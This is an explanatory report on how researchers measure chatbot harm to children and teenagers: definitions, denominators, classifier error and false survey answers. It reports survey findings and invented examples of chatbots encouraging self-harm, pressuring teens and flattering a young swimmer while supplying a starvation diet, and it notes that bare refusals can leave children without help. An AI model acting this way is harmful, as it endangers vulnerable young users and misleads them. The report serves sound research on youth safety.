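# Measuring how often chatbots harm young users

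## What counts as a case, and what it is counted against

Children and teenagers use AI chatbots for homework, fun and advice, and some confide in them. A few such relationships have ended in a death. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI character. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reports that the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated their son's suicidal thoughts. Nobody has a direct count of how often chatbots harm young people. Researchers, companies and campaigners publish estimates, but they count different events and divide them by different totals, so the estimates can seldom be compared.

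### Products, ages and how many young people use chatbots

Most of the products in question are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, offer company or emotional support, often through an invented character. The two kinds overlap. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's legislative commission on technology, JCOTS, rejects the distinction as a basis for policy, on the grounds that the risks come from the underlying language models and from design features that both kinds share. Survey figures also suggest an overlap. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that 12% of US teenagers had at some time got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Only 9% used Character.AI, so some of that support must have come from other products.

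"Young" here means under 18. The most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13, and the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, starts its teenage surveys at the same age. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 64% of teenagers had ever used a chatbot, based on Pew's survey of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025. The figure was 57% for those aged 13 and 14 and 68% for those aged 15 to 17.

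Children under 13 also use chatbots, regardless of age rules. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media use, surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 for a census released in October 2026. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. Among 9- to 12-year-olds, 26% used AI at least weekly, as did 47% of teenagers. A study of harm that starts at age 13 therefore leaves out a large group of users who may be less able to cope with a bad reply.

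Even these simple figures depend on how the question is worded. For its October census, Common Sense Media (2026) asked how young people spend their free time, which leaves out children who use chatbots only in class. A survey from March of the same year was not limited to free time, and Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) puts chatbot use among 9- to 12-year-olds at 58%, compared with "nearly half" in the census. In the March survey, 67% of all 9- to 17-year-olds used chatbots, while 86% used AI of some kind. The second figure is higher mostly because it includes the AI summaries at the top of search results.

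Estimates also depend on who is asked. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 in schools and found that 90% had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The free-time wording cannot explain the whole gap, because the figure was still 67% in the March survey, which lacked that wording. The schools that took part, or the setting in which pupils answered, may account for the rest. In Pew's survey, which paired each teenager with a parent, about half of the parents said that their teenager used chatbots.

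Definitions distort estimates most for AI companions. In July 2025 Common Sense Media issued a press release titled *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). Michael Robb has explained in a presentation that the survey's definition covered chatting about one's day, talking through feelings and role-playing with fictional characters, but excluded tools that just answer questions. A few months later Pew asked teenagers about casual conversation with chatbots, and 16% said they had ever had one. Much of the difference probably comes from what respondents took "companion" to mean. An estimate of harm based on the larger figure starts with more than four times as many young people at risk as one based on Pew's.

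### Exposure, harmful interaction and harm

Headlines about children and chatbots tend not to distinguish between exposure, harmful interactions and harm. *Exposure* means encountering risky content, such as a sexual scene or a passage about self-injury. A *harmful interaction* is an exchange in which a chatbot's output, or its failure to respond properly, could plausibly injure the young user, whether or not it does. *Harm* is actual injury to the young person, such as distress, self-injury, exploitation or lost schooling. Research on children's internet use has long distinguished risk from injury. *Exploring the relationship between cyberbullying and unnatural child death*, for instance, uses "Internet risk" to mean only the possibility of an unpleasant outcome.

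The counts can differ widely, as an invented conversation shows. A fourteen-year-old swimmer tells a chatbot that she wants to lose weight for a competition in ten days and has skipped lunch all week. The chatbot cheerfully gives her a meal plan with far too little food for a girl her age, compliments her discipline, and doesn't mention the skipped lunches.

A researcher who counts exposure records a case as soon as the diet plan appears on the user's screen. A researcher who counts harmful interactions also records one, because the plan could injure her and the chatbot didn't respond to her remark about lunch. A researcher who counts harm has to know what she does next. If she shows the plan to her sister, laughs at it and eats dinner, there is no harm to record. If she follows it and faints at training on the fourth day, the case belongs in all three counts, although someone would still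 have to ask whether she would have starved herself without the chatbot.

Suppose the chatbot instead explains why starving before a race is dangerous, asks about the lunches and suggests that she talk to a parent. If a survey later asks her whether a chatbot has ever discussed extreme dieting with her, she can truthfully say yes, and the conversation will count as exposure even though the reply was good. Or suppose the chatbot only replies that it cannot help. A filter that checks the output for forbidden material would pass that reply, even though a girl who has just mentioned a week of missed meals got no help.

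Some practitioners would call that refusal a harmful interaction. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) showed invented messages from children in trouble, each with two real chatbot replies, to 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable children. Several thought that a bare refusal could do damage, because a child who asks for help and gets none may stop asking. They also faulted replies that broke no rule, such as one that gave an invented fourteen-year-old gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner without comment. These are expert judgements on single replies, and the study followed no children, so they help identify what could plausibly injure a child but not how often injury happens.

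The gap matters because many automatic counts rest on the chatbot's output alone. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) presents an audit of 17 safety systems, none of which had a category for a user who discloses harm that happened outside the chat. If a child mentions that someone at home hits her and the chatbot changes the subject, such systems have no category for the exchange, however accurate they are.

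Other counts include more than harm. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 published incidents involving children and AI, and they defined an incident to include both plausible harm and a credible risk of it. They also included children who never used the system, such as schoolgirls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo whose classmates made fake nude pictures of them. The total is a reasonable measure of what reaches the public record about children and AI, but it is not an accurate count of young people harmed by chatbots.

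### The total and the time window

A rate is the number of cases divided by a *denominator*, the total against which the cases are counted. An older finding about the internet shows how much the choice of denominator matters. *Czech Adolescents’ Face-to-Face Meetings With People from the Internet* summarises a pan-European survey of 9- to 16-year-olds in which 11% of those who had met an online contact in person felt bothered afterwards. That was about 1% of all the children surveyed. Of the bothered children, 11% reported sexual harm, or roughly one in a thousand of all the children surveyed. A headline writer could accurately report "one in nine", "one in a hundred" or "one in a thousand" from the same data.

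Chatbot figures also depend on who is included in the total. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 17% of chatbot users said that a chatbot had shown or told them something unsuitable for their age. That is about 11% of all 9- to 17-year-olds, including those who don't use chatbots.

A measure of harm also depends on the period chosen. *Prevalence* is the share of a defined group that has had an experience, either ever or within a stated period. *Incidence* is the number of new cases in a defined group over a stated period. Pew's figures on ordinary chatbot use show how the period affects prevalence. Among the same teenagers, interviewed over two weeks, 28% used chatbots daily, 46% used them at least several times a week, and 64% had ever used them.

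The spread is far greater for rare events. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, the same 400 use a chatbot every week, on four days each, and receive 20 messages from it on each of those days. In one week, four of these users each have one harmful interaction, which takes place on a single day and involves two of the chatbot's messages.

| What is counted | Cases | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
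| Messages | 8 | 32,000 messages | 0.025% |
| Days of use | 4 | 1,600 days of use | 0.25% |
| Teenagers, this week | 4 | 1,000 teenagers | 0.4% |
| Users, this week | 4 | 400 weekly users | 1% |
| Teenagers, at least once in a year | 4 to 208 | 1,000 teenagers | 0.4% to 20.8% |

The last row is a range because the weekly figure doesn't determine how many teenagers are affected over a year. The total is 4 out of 1,000 if the same four teenagers get into trouble every week, and 208 out of 1,000 if it is four different ones each time. If every user runs an independent 1% risk each week, the share of users affected at least once in 52 weeks is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%, which is 163 teenagers. The true number is probably lower than that, since some young people are more vulnerable than others and will be affected repeatedly.

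Incidence counts only new cases, so it distinguishes four different teenagers each week from the same four every week. It stays at four a week all year if the teenagers are new each week, but drops to zero after the first week if they are the same four, even though weekly prevalence does not change.

None of these rates is more correct than the others. A company working from its own logs can most easily calculate the weekly and per-message rates, and OpenAI has published weekly ones. Survey researchers more often ask whether something has ever happened, which produces a figure that can only rise as a teenager gets older. A weekly rate well below 1% and a survey result of 15% may therefore be consistent measurements of the same behaviour.

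### When the count itself is wrong

So far the example has assumed that somebody knows which four teenagers had the harmful interaction. In practice a survey question or a classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories) has to pick them out, and it makes two kinds of mistake. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it detects. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. One minus the specificity is the *false-positive rate*, the share of non-cases wrongly counted as cases. Together they fix what an investigator will see:

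observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Suppose that 2% of teenagers have had a given kind of harmful interaction, and that a survey question about it has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 teenagers, 20 are true cases, and 16 of them answer yes. Of the other 980, 49 also answer yes. The survey therefore counts 65 cases, or 6.5%, which is more than three times the true share. Only about a quarter of those 65 are real.

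When an experience is rare, false positives distort the observed share more than missed cases do. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which the best available moderation system missed roughly one in three risky conversations between young people and AI, a sensitivity of about 67%. Using that figure in the example instead of 80% lowers the observed share only from 6.5% to 6.2%. Keeping sensitivity at 80% but lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% reduces the share to 2.6%. Nearly everyone is a non-case, so a small error rate among them affects the result more than a large error rate among the true cases. With a 5% false-positive rate, the question would yield 5% even if there were no true cases.

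The bias shrinks and then reverses as the experience becomes more common. At a true share of 20%, the same question gives exactly the right answer, because in every 1,000 teenagers it misses 40 real cases and wrongly counts 40 others. At a true share of 50%, it gives 42.5%. The same wording can therefore overstate a rare harm and understate a common one within a single questionnaire.

An investigator who knew both error rates could run the formula backwards:

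true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the 6.5% in the example, this correction gives the true 2%, but the result depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. If the investigator assumes a rate of 4%, the estimate becomes 3.3%, and at 6% it becomes 0.7%. An uncertainty of one percentage point either way therefore produces an almost fivefold range of estimates, and few surveys measure their false-positive rate that precisely, if they measure it at all.

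### The sources of evidence

Published estimates draw on four kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness. Surveys of young people can find experiences that no one else recorded, but when an event is rare, a few false answers can outnumber the true ones, and other respondents don't disclose what happened. Surveys that a young person can enter only through a parent, such as Pew's, also miss families in which the parent declines, and Cha and colleagues warn that the young people at highest risk are the least likely to appear in this kind of research. Parental monitoring apps capture real conversations, but only those of children whose parents chose to install the software. Telemetry, the usage and conversation data that a company collects from its own product, covers enormous numbers of users, but the accuracy of the resulting estimates depends on a classifier's error rates and on the company's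 guess at who is under 18. Incident reports are records of single alleged cases from the press, courts, regulators, helplines or public databases. They often describe the most serious cases in detail, but they include only cases that somebody reported and provide no denominator for calculating a rate.

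## What teenagers report in surveys

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, co-directors of the Cyberbullying Research Center, published one of the largest surveys of young people's bad experiences with chatbots in the *Journal of Adolescence* in 2026. They asked 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of harmful or unsafe interaction, and 47.1% reported at least one. In two other US surveys, 34% and 17% of young users reported an uncomfortable or unsuitable experience. Much of the difference between these figures comes from what the researchers asked and whom they asked. Many surveys on the subject include no question about bad experiences.

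### Who the 47.1% are

Rates for individual survey items range from less than a tenth to about a third. The figures below come from *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, an announcement by Florida Atlantic University, Hinduja's employer; *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (2026), Gallagher's guide for parents; and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a scholarly review.

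| What the teenager reported about a chatbot | Share |
|---|---|
| It asked for personal information that made them uncomfortable | 32.3% |
| They felt manipulated or pressured by it | 23.1% |
| It encouraged unethical or illegal behaviour | 18.7% |
| It shared false information about them | 17% |
| It encouraged self-harm | 14.7% |
| It encouraged suicidal thoughts | 13.0% |
| It was dishonest | 12.1% |
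| It was biased | 9% |

Teenagers also reported that chatbots had pressed them to reveal secrets, drawn them into inappropriate conversations or made them feel monitored.

Gallagher describes the 47.1% who had a bad experience as a share of teenagers who use chatbots, while the review describes them as a share of the whole sample. The university's announcement contains both versions, with "nearly half of users" near the top and "nearly half of the teens surveyed" further down. About 60.2% of the sample, or some 2,090 teenagers, had ever used a chatbot. If 47.1% of those users had a bad experience, that is about 980 teenagers, or 28% of the sample. If the figure covers everyone surveyed, it is about 1,630 teenagers, which would be 78% of users.

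The base is probably chatbot users. Hinduja refers to "nearly half of young users" in the announcement, and teenagers who have never used a chatbot can hardly report experiences with one. If so, 28% is the number to compare with surveys of all teenagers.

It is harder to tell how well the sample represents American teenagers. Florida Atlantic University calls the sample of 3,466 nationally representative, but its announcement doesn't give the recruitment method, the exact questions or the period they covered. Researchers use "nationally representative" for very different designs. For a *probability panel*, a polling organisation recruits members by random sampling, usually of home addresses. Members of an *opt-in panel* sign themselves up, usually for rewards, and pollsters then weight the answers so that the age, sex and ethnic mix matches the census. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb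 and Mann, 2025), the Common Sense Media report on AI companions, also describes its survey as nationally representative. Of its 1,060 teenagers, 719 came from a probability panel and 341 from an opt-in panel.

Some answers suggest that the teenagers in Hinduja and Patchin's sample differ from those in other surveys. Of the chatbot users in that sample, 60.1% had turned to a chatbot for friendship and more than a third for romantic companionship. Robb and Mann found that 9% of all teenagers used or saw an AI companion as a friend (about 13% of companion users) and 8% used one for romance or flirting (about 11% of companion users). In *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), a survey by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, 11% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 reported flirty, romantic or sexual conversations with a chatbot.

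The gap may come from differences in wording, a sample with unusually intense users, or false answers. A different definition of "chatbot" seems unlikely to explain all of it. Gallagher treats the survey's "conversational AI" as another name for AI companions, but Robb and Mann also asked about companions and found far lower figures.

The differences between groups are also odd. Thirteen-year-olds reported several of the harms more often than older teenagers did. Boys reported many of them more often than girls, and heterosexual teenagers more often than LGBTQ+ teenagers. The researchers call the last result counterintuitive because earlier studies found more online risk among LGBTQ+ youth.

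### How the total grows with the list

The share of users who report at least one risk depends on how many risks the survey asks about. Suppose that each risk has affected 5% of users, independently of the others. The share who report at least one of *k* risks is then 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 5% for one risk, 14% for three, 30% for seven and 49% for thirteen. A longer questionnaire therefore produces a higher total even when its respondents have had no worse experiences with chatbots. False "yes" answers also raise the total more as the list gets longer.

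The formula overshoots because the same teenagers tend to report several experiences. Applied to the eight rates in the table above, it predicts that 79% of users would report at least one of those eight experiences, but only 47.1% reported at least one of all 13. The eight rates add up to about 140%, so every 100 users gave about 140 yes answers to these eight questions. Those answers came from the roughly 47 users who reported anything, which is an average of about three each. Including the other five questions could only raise that average.

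The 47.1% includes many teenagers who reported several kinds of bad experience. A teenager who only found a chatbot biased counts the same as one whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm. A breakdown by how many kinds of bad experience each teenager reported would be more informative.

The total also depends heavily on its most common item, the question about personal information. Without that item, the total could be between 23.1% and 47.1%, depending on how many teenagers reported nothing else. The item is also one of the hardest to classify, because a chatbot that asks where a user lives might be collecting data it should not have or trying to find a local helpline.

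One common item dominates the results of a New Zealand survey even more. *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), by the online safety nonprofit Netsafe and two partner organisations, covers 1,202 people aged 13 to 24, 96% of them under 18. In the previous 12 months, 69% had encountered at least one of seven AI-related risks. But 60% had encountered incorrect information, which could mean any factual error they noticed in a chatbot's answer. The other six risks together added only about nine percentage points to the total.

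The list also covered much more than chatbots. It included fake or misleading media, which 37% had come across, and scams that used AI, which 24% had come across. The items closest to harmful conversation were unsafe or inappropriate advice and pressure to keep engaging with an AI tool, at roughly 15% each.

Netsafe then asked whether any of seven harms had affected the respondents personally, and 74% chose none of them. The most common harm was becoming too reliant on an AI tool, at 11%. About 1,000 respondents also rated how serious their most serious experience was. Of these, 244 called it at least a bit serious, including 60 who chose "quite serious" and 25 who chose "very serious". About 2.5% therefore reported a very serious experience, compared with the 69% who had encountered a risk.

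These are not national rates, because the respondents chose to take part, 70% were female, and about three quarters lived in or around Wellington and Auckland. But the sample cannot explain the drop, because nearly the same people answered each question.

### What each wording picks up

Robb and Mann asked teenagers, "Have you ever felt uncomfortable with something an AI companion has said or done?" Of the 758 who had used a companion, 34% said they had (19% "once or twice", 9% "occasionally" and 6% "frequently"). That is about 24% of all 1,060 teenagers surveyed. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) called the 34% a "stunning stat".

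A harmless reply can make a teenager uncomfortable. She may find it creepy when an AI companion professes love, or feel uneasy when a chatbot sensibly asks whether she is safe at home. The question about discomfort does not separate these cases from sexual content or cruelty. It can also miss harmful interactions that the user enjoyed, and Robb and Mann warn that a lack of reported discomfort doesn't mean an exchange was safe.

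In its March 2026 survey, Common Sense Media asked young people whether a chatbot had ever told or shown them anything that they felt "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". Of 823 chatbot users aged 9 to 17, 9% said this had happened once and 8% said more than once. Another 6% preferred not to say, so the true total for this sample could be as high as 23%.

The new figure is half the one from a year earlier, but the drop may come from differences between the surveys rather than from safer chatbots. The newer survey covered a wider age range and asked about all chatbots, not only companions. Many of the users this added may have done little more than ask for homework help. No study has asked the same teenagers both questions, which would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

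Hinduja and Patchin's items about encouragement are narrower and far more serious, and their results are difficult to reconcile with Common Sense Media's. Any message that encourages self-harm should count as "not okay", so the 17% should include everyone who received one, plus everyone who saw sexual content, slurs or gore. Yet 14.7% of Hinduja and Patchin's respondents reported encouragement to self-harm, which is only one of those experiences. The younger children in the Common Sense sample may lower its rate. People also remember more when given a list of specific experiences than when asked one general question, so some teenagers who answered no to Common Sense Media might have answered yes to a list. If neither explains the gap, the samples must differ greatly or one set of answers is badly wrong.

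Even "encouraged" is vague. Gallagher describes the relevant items as covering exposure to messages that promote self-harm or suicide, whereas *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* uses the word "encouraged". A teenager who saw a villain in a role-play game urge a character to jump could count it under either description. Another might recall a chatbot that agreed her life was hopeless but never mentioned self-harm. The second exchange is probably more dangerous, but it fits the question less well.

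All of these questions could miss the harm to the swimmer with the starvation diet in the earlier example. The plan pleased her, so she felt no discomfort. It looked like ordinary sports advice, so she wouldn't call it unsuitable for her age. She would report encouragement of risky behaviour only if she already knew the diet was risky. If asked whether the chatbot had helped, she would probably say yes.

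Wording also affects estimates of dependence. Common Sense Media found that 20% of AI users aged 9 to 17 thought it would be somewhat or very hard to go without AI for a month. Among those who used AI for homework, 16% had difficulty starting or finishing it when AI wasn't available. Netsafe asked its respondents whether they had become "too reliant", which it did not define, and 11% said they had. The homework question comes closest to measuring lost schooling, but it doesn't show whether the pupils would have struggled anyway.

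### Surveys that measure use

RAND, a US research institute, has twice asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had used AI for mental health advice. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, reported that 13.1% had. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, reported 19.2%. Both surveys used probability panels. Of the people contacted, 1,058 of 2,125 responded to the first survey and 1,009 of 1,727 responded to the second.

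The headline figures include adults aged 18 to 21, whose rates were 22.2% in the first survey and 24.1% in the second. Together with the survey weights, these imply that the rate among 12- to 17-year-olds rose from about 8% to about 16%. If the two surveys measured the same thing, the rate rose more steeply among minors than the headline figures suggest.

The researchers did not ask quite the same question in both surveys. In the earlier one, they asked about seeking "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. In the later one, they asked about AI chatbots, named more products as examples, including Character.AI, and added "stressed" to the list of feelings. A pupil who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam fits the later version better. The earlier survey drew on two panels, and the later one on only one of them. The later paper dates the earlier survey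 to 2024, but the earlier paper gives February and March 2025, so the rise took place over eight or nine months, not a year.

Frequency of use is another reason for caution. Among those who sought advice, 65.5% did so at least monthly in the earlier survey, compared with 42.8% in the later one. As a share of everyone surveyed, monthly users went from 8.6% to 8.2%, so all of the growth was among people who sought advice less than once a month. They may be newcomers who tried it once or twice, or people counted only because of the broader wording.

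Neither figure measures harm, because someone who asks a chatbot for advice when sad may get a good answer, a useless one or a dangerous one. In the earlier survey, 92.7% of users found the advice somewhat or very helpful, as did 91.7% in the later one. The later figure is based on fewer than 200 people, of whom 25.0% chose "very helpful", 66.7% "somewhat helpful" and 8.3% "not helpful". That 8.3% is not an estimate of harm either, since useless advice doesn't necessarily injure anyone. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of safety, because a chatbot's flattery may make its advice seem helpful, as McBain and colleagues point out. They did not ask what happened to users afterwards.

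Thorn also asked young people what they used chatbots for. Among users aged 9 to 17, 31% had asked for help with something scary or confusing that had happened to them, and 26% had looked for information or advice about puberty or sexual health. The chatbot's response to either kind of request could be helpful or harmful. Flirty, romantic or sexual conversations, which 11% had had, are closer to harmful interactions, particularly as the survey included nine-year-olds. But the question groups mild flirting with explicit sex, and the answers don't show whether the chatbot refused, played along or started it.

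In the same report, 51% of minors had a "potentially harmful online experience". This figure covers bullying, unwelcome contact and sexual approaches on platforms such as Snapchat and Roblox. Readers could easily mistake it for a chatbot result, but it doesn't include answers to Thorn's questions about chatbots.

Other measures of use are more ambiguous. Robb and Mann found that 33% of companion users had chosen to discuss something important or serious with a companion instead of a person, and that 24% had shared personal or private information with one. They describe these patterns as concerning and may well be right, but some of the 33% may have had nobody else to talk to, and the 24% includes teenagers who gave only their real first name. These survey questions identify young people who may be at risk, but they don't cover what the companion replied.

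Surveys of how many teenagers use chatbots, and how often, are even further from measuring harm. Pew's autumn 2025 survey, which Faverio and Sidoti describe, provides a good denominator for a rate of harm among American teenagers, but it doesn't count cases of harm. The October 2026 census also covered enjoyment, and according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, only 11% of teenage users and 15% of users aged 9 to 12 enjoyed AI "a lot". Low enjoyment isn't evidence of harm either, since children may not enjoy using a harmless tool such as a word processor.

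### The surveys side by side

In the table, "probability" and "opt-in" are types of panel. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so "ever" covers at most about three and a half years for most products, and much less for a child who started using them recently.

| Survey | Population | Recruitment | Question | Window | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinduja and Patchin, as described by Florida Atlantic University | 3,466 in the US, aged 13–17 | "Nationally representative", method not given | Any of 13 harmful or unsafe interactions with a chatbot | Not given | 47.1%, probably of users |
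| Robb and Mann, spring 2025 | 1,060 in the US, aged 13–17 | Probability (719) and opt-in (341) | Felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did | Ever | 34% of companion users |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 in the US, aged 9–17 | Survey by the polling firm SSRS | Chatbot said or showed something not okay or not meant for their age | Ever | 17% of chatbot users |
| Netsafe, 2026 | 1,202 in New Zealand, aged 13–24 | Self-selected | Encountered any of seven AI-related risks | 12 months | 69% of respondents |
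| McBain and colleagues, early 2025 | 1,058 in the US, aged 12–21 | Probability, two panels | Sought advice or help from AI when sad, angry or nervous | Ever | 13.1% of respondents |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 1,009 in the US, aged 12–21 | Probability, one panel | Asked a chatbot for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Ever | 19.2% of respondents |
| Thorn, late 2025 | 1,003 in the US, aged 9–17 | Opt-in, through parents | Had flirty, romantic or sexual conversations with a chatbot | Ever | 11% of chatbot users |
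| Faverio and Sidoti, autumn 2025 | 1,458 in the US, aged 13–17 | Probability, each with a parent | Used a chatbot | Ever | 64% of respondents |

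## Teenagers who report things that did not happen

Every rate in that table is calculated as if everyone who answered yes was telling the truth. Most of them probably were, and a few false answers barely change the rate for a common experience, such as using a chatbot. But for a rare one, such as a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts, a few false answers per hundred teenagers could make up much of the total.

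### Why rare events suffer most

In June 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published an online opt-in survey in which 4% of respondents said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent COVID-19. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey with the same wording and sample provider, first on 600 people and then on 688. They added questions to catch unreliable respondents, such as whether the person had ever suffered a fatal heart attack. In the second round, anyone who reported drinking bleach also had to confirm it. Every report of swallowing a cleaning product came from an unreliable respondent.

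The paper lists CloudResearch, which sells a screening service, among its authors' employers, so the authors had some commercial interest in this result. But other records also make the CDC figure hard to believe. Four per cent of American adults is about ten million people, whereas reported incidents with disinfectants among adults rose by at most a few thousand in the first three months of the pandemic.

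False answers did so much damage because almost everyone surveyed was a non-case, and any of them could claim to have drunk bleach.

The same thing happened in the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent to Adult Health (Add Health), which gave American pupils a questionnaire at school and later interviewed many of them at home. WLRN (2014), a public radio station, reports that 19% of those who had claimed to be adopted were not, according to their parents. Of the 253 who had claimed to use an artificial limb, interviewers could confirm only two. The share of false claims was therefore much higher for limbs (99%) than for adoption, but teenagers need not have lied more often about limbs. Enough teenagers are adopted for the true claims to outnumber the false ones, while hardly any have an artificial limb.

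In an article for Medical Xpress (2017), researchers who had searched the Add Health data for jokers concluded that more than 98% of the young people had told the truth. That is compatible with the false reports of artificial limbs. If 2% of respondents give false answers, they can add at most two percentage points to any item. This makes little difference when 60% of teenagers have done something, but when something has happened to only one in a thousand, the false reports could far outnumber the true ones.

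### Jokers, careless answers and rewards

One cause of false answers is the *mischievous responder*, a young person who deliberately gives false, usually extreme, answers for amusement. In *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, Robinson-Cimpian (2014) looked for young people who gave extreme answers to several questions, because a single extreme answer may well be true. For example, WLRN reports that 41% of the pupils who said they were transgender also said they were extremely tall or short, and 41% said they were in a gang.

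Teenagers who give joke answers often claim to belong to a minority, and a few false members can change the average of a small group. *Questionnaire and Interview Inconsistencies Exaggerated Differences Between Adopted and Nonadopted Adolescents* (Fan, Miller and colleagues, 2002) found this effect in the Add Health survey, where some teenagers falsely said they were adopted. These teenagers had also given extreme answers to other questions. Once researchers excluded them, adopted and other teenagers no longer differed significantly in drug use, drinking or skipping school, and an earlier paper had to be retracted.

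Robinson-Cimpian, who now publishes as Cimpian, turned this into a general test. The researcher counts each pupil's unlikely answers to questions unrelated to the topic, drops the pupils with the most, and checks whether the difference between groups remains. Robinson-Cimpian found that every group difference in the data was extremely sensitive to whether these pupils were included.

Researchers disagree about how far joking explains the Add Health results on sexuality. More than 70% of the teenagers who reported not being heterosexual had "gone straight" in later rounds, and Medical Xpress (2014) reports that Ritch Savin-Williams and Kara Joyner partly blamed pranksters. The researchers who estimated honesty at above 98% found that lesbian, gay and bisexual teenagers were no more likely than others to joke. A changed answer is also weaker evidence of joking than a missing artificial limb,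 because teenagers' attractions can change and some may hide them later.

A Norwegian school survey, which Litman and colleagues also describe, tested for false answers by asking almost 12,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 about a drug that did not exist. Two per cent said someone had offered it to them, and 0.5%, or about 60 pupils, said they had used it. Those 60 also claimed heavy use of real drugs. Excluding them markedly lowered the rates for heroin, LSD and cocaine, and boys no longer appeared more likely than girls to use hard drugs.

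Careless respondents just want to finish the survey and don't mean to deceive. One sign of carelessness is *straightlining*, or giving the same answer to a long run of questions. Skogen, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use*, looked for it in the answers of 3,285 Norwegian pupils aged 16 and over to 64 statements about social media. They flagged the 8.6% of boys and 2.9% of girls who gave at least 16 identical answers in a row. When a survey lists possible harms, a careless pupil who always ticks "no" hides any real case and looks like an honest pupil with nothing to report, while one who always ticks "yes" adds a false case to every item.

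*Bogus respondents* want only the reward and make no effort to answer truthfully. They are mainly a problem for opt-in panels, whose members can take one survey after another. Many bogus respondents say yes to nearly everything, since a "no" to an early question may end the survey without payment.

### Pew's test of screening

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of finding bogus respondents in an opt-in survey that Pew ran in November 2024 with 11,114 US adults. One method used four *trap questions*, to which the true answer is almost certainly no. Fizzypress is an invented social network, but 6% said they used it, and 9% said they had received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920. Another 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two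 were ever built. Some respondents said yes to more than one question, and 18% said yes to at least one. A survey with only the space station question, the most effective of the four, would have missed nearly half of that 18%.

To see whether the screening helped, Mercer counted habitual yes-sayers, defined as people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions.

| Screening method | Share of respondents removed | Habitual yes-sayers among the rest |
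|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% |
| Automated prescreening | 48% | 2% |
| Matching to voter records | 64% | 12% |

Matching respondents to voter records made the problem worse because it required a name and address. About half of the respondents refused to give them, and only 3% of those who refused were habitual yes-sayers, compared with 12% of those who agreed. The method therefore excluded many cautious, honest people and kept bogus respondents whose details matched a real voter, even if that voter was possibly someone else.

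Some of the improvement from trap questions is to be expected, because someone who says yes to everything will also say yes to a trap. But screening also reduced a different error, which came from respondents picking whichever option was listed first. Being first raised an option's share by an average of seven percentage points before screening and three afterwards. Nobody knew which respondents were bogus, so Mercer could not calculate how many of them the traps missed or how many honest people they excluded.

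Random recruitment seems to keep out most habitual yes-sayers. In an earlier Pew comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents were habitual yes-sayers, compared with 1% to 2% of people on probability panels. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a similar gap on a single question. In an opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its probability panel the same question.

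### From adults to minors

Some of this should apply to teenagers, because false answers distort estimates of rare experiences most, whatever the respondent's age. Some teenagers also have a reason to rush through surveys. *Initial experimentation with tobacco is associated with subsequent tobacco use patterns* describes a US youth panel whose members earned points toward prizes for each survey they completed.

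The 18% figure can't be assumed to hold for teenagers, because it comes from one sample of adults and teenage samples can look very different. In the Australian survey behind *Students' perceptions of the rules and restrictions of gender at school*, 66 of 2,449 respondents aged 13 to 18, or 2.7%, failed an attention check, and the researchers removed another seven for malicious answers. The rate may be lower because the checks were easier, or because these teenagers had responded to an advertisement about a subject that mattered to them.

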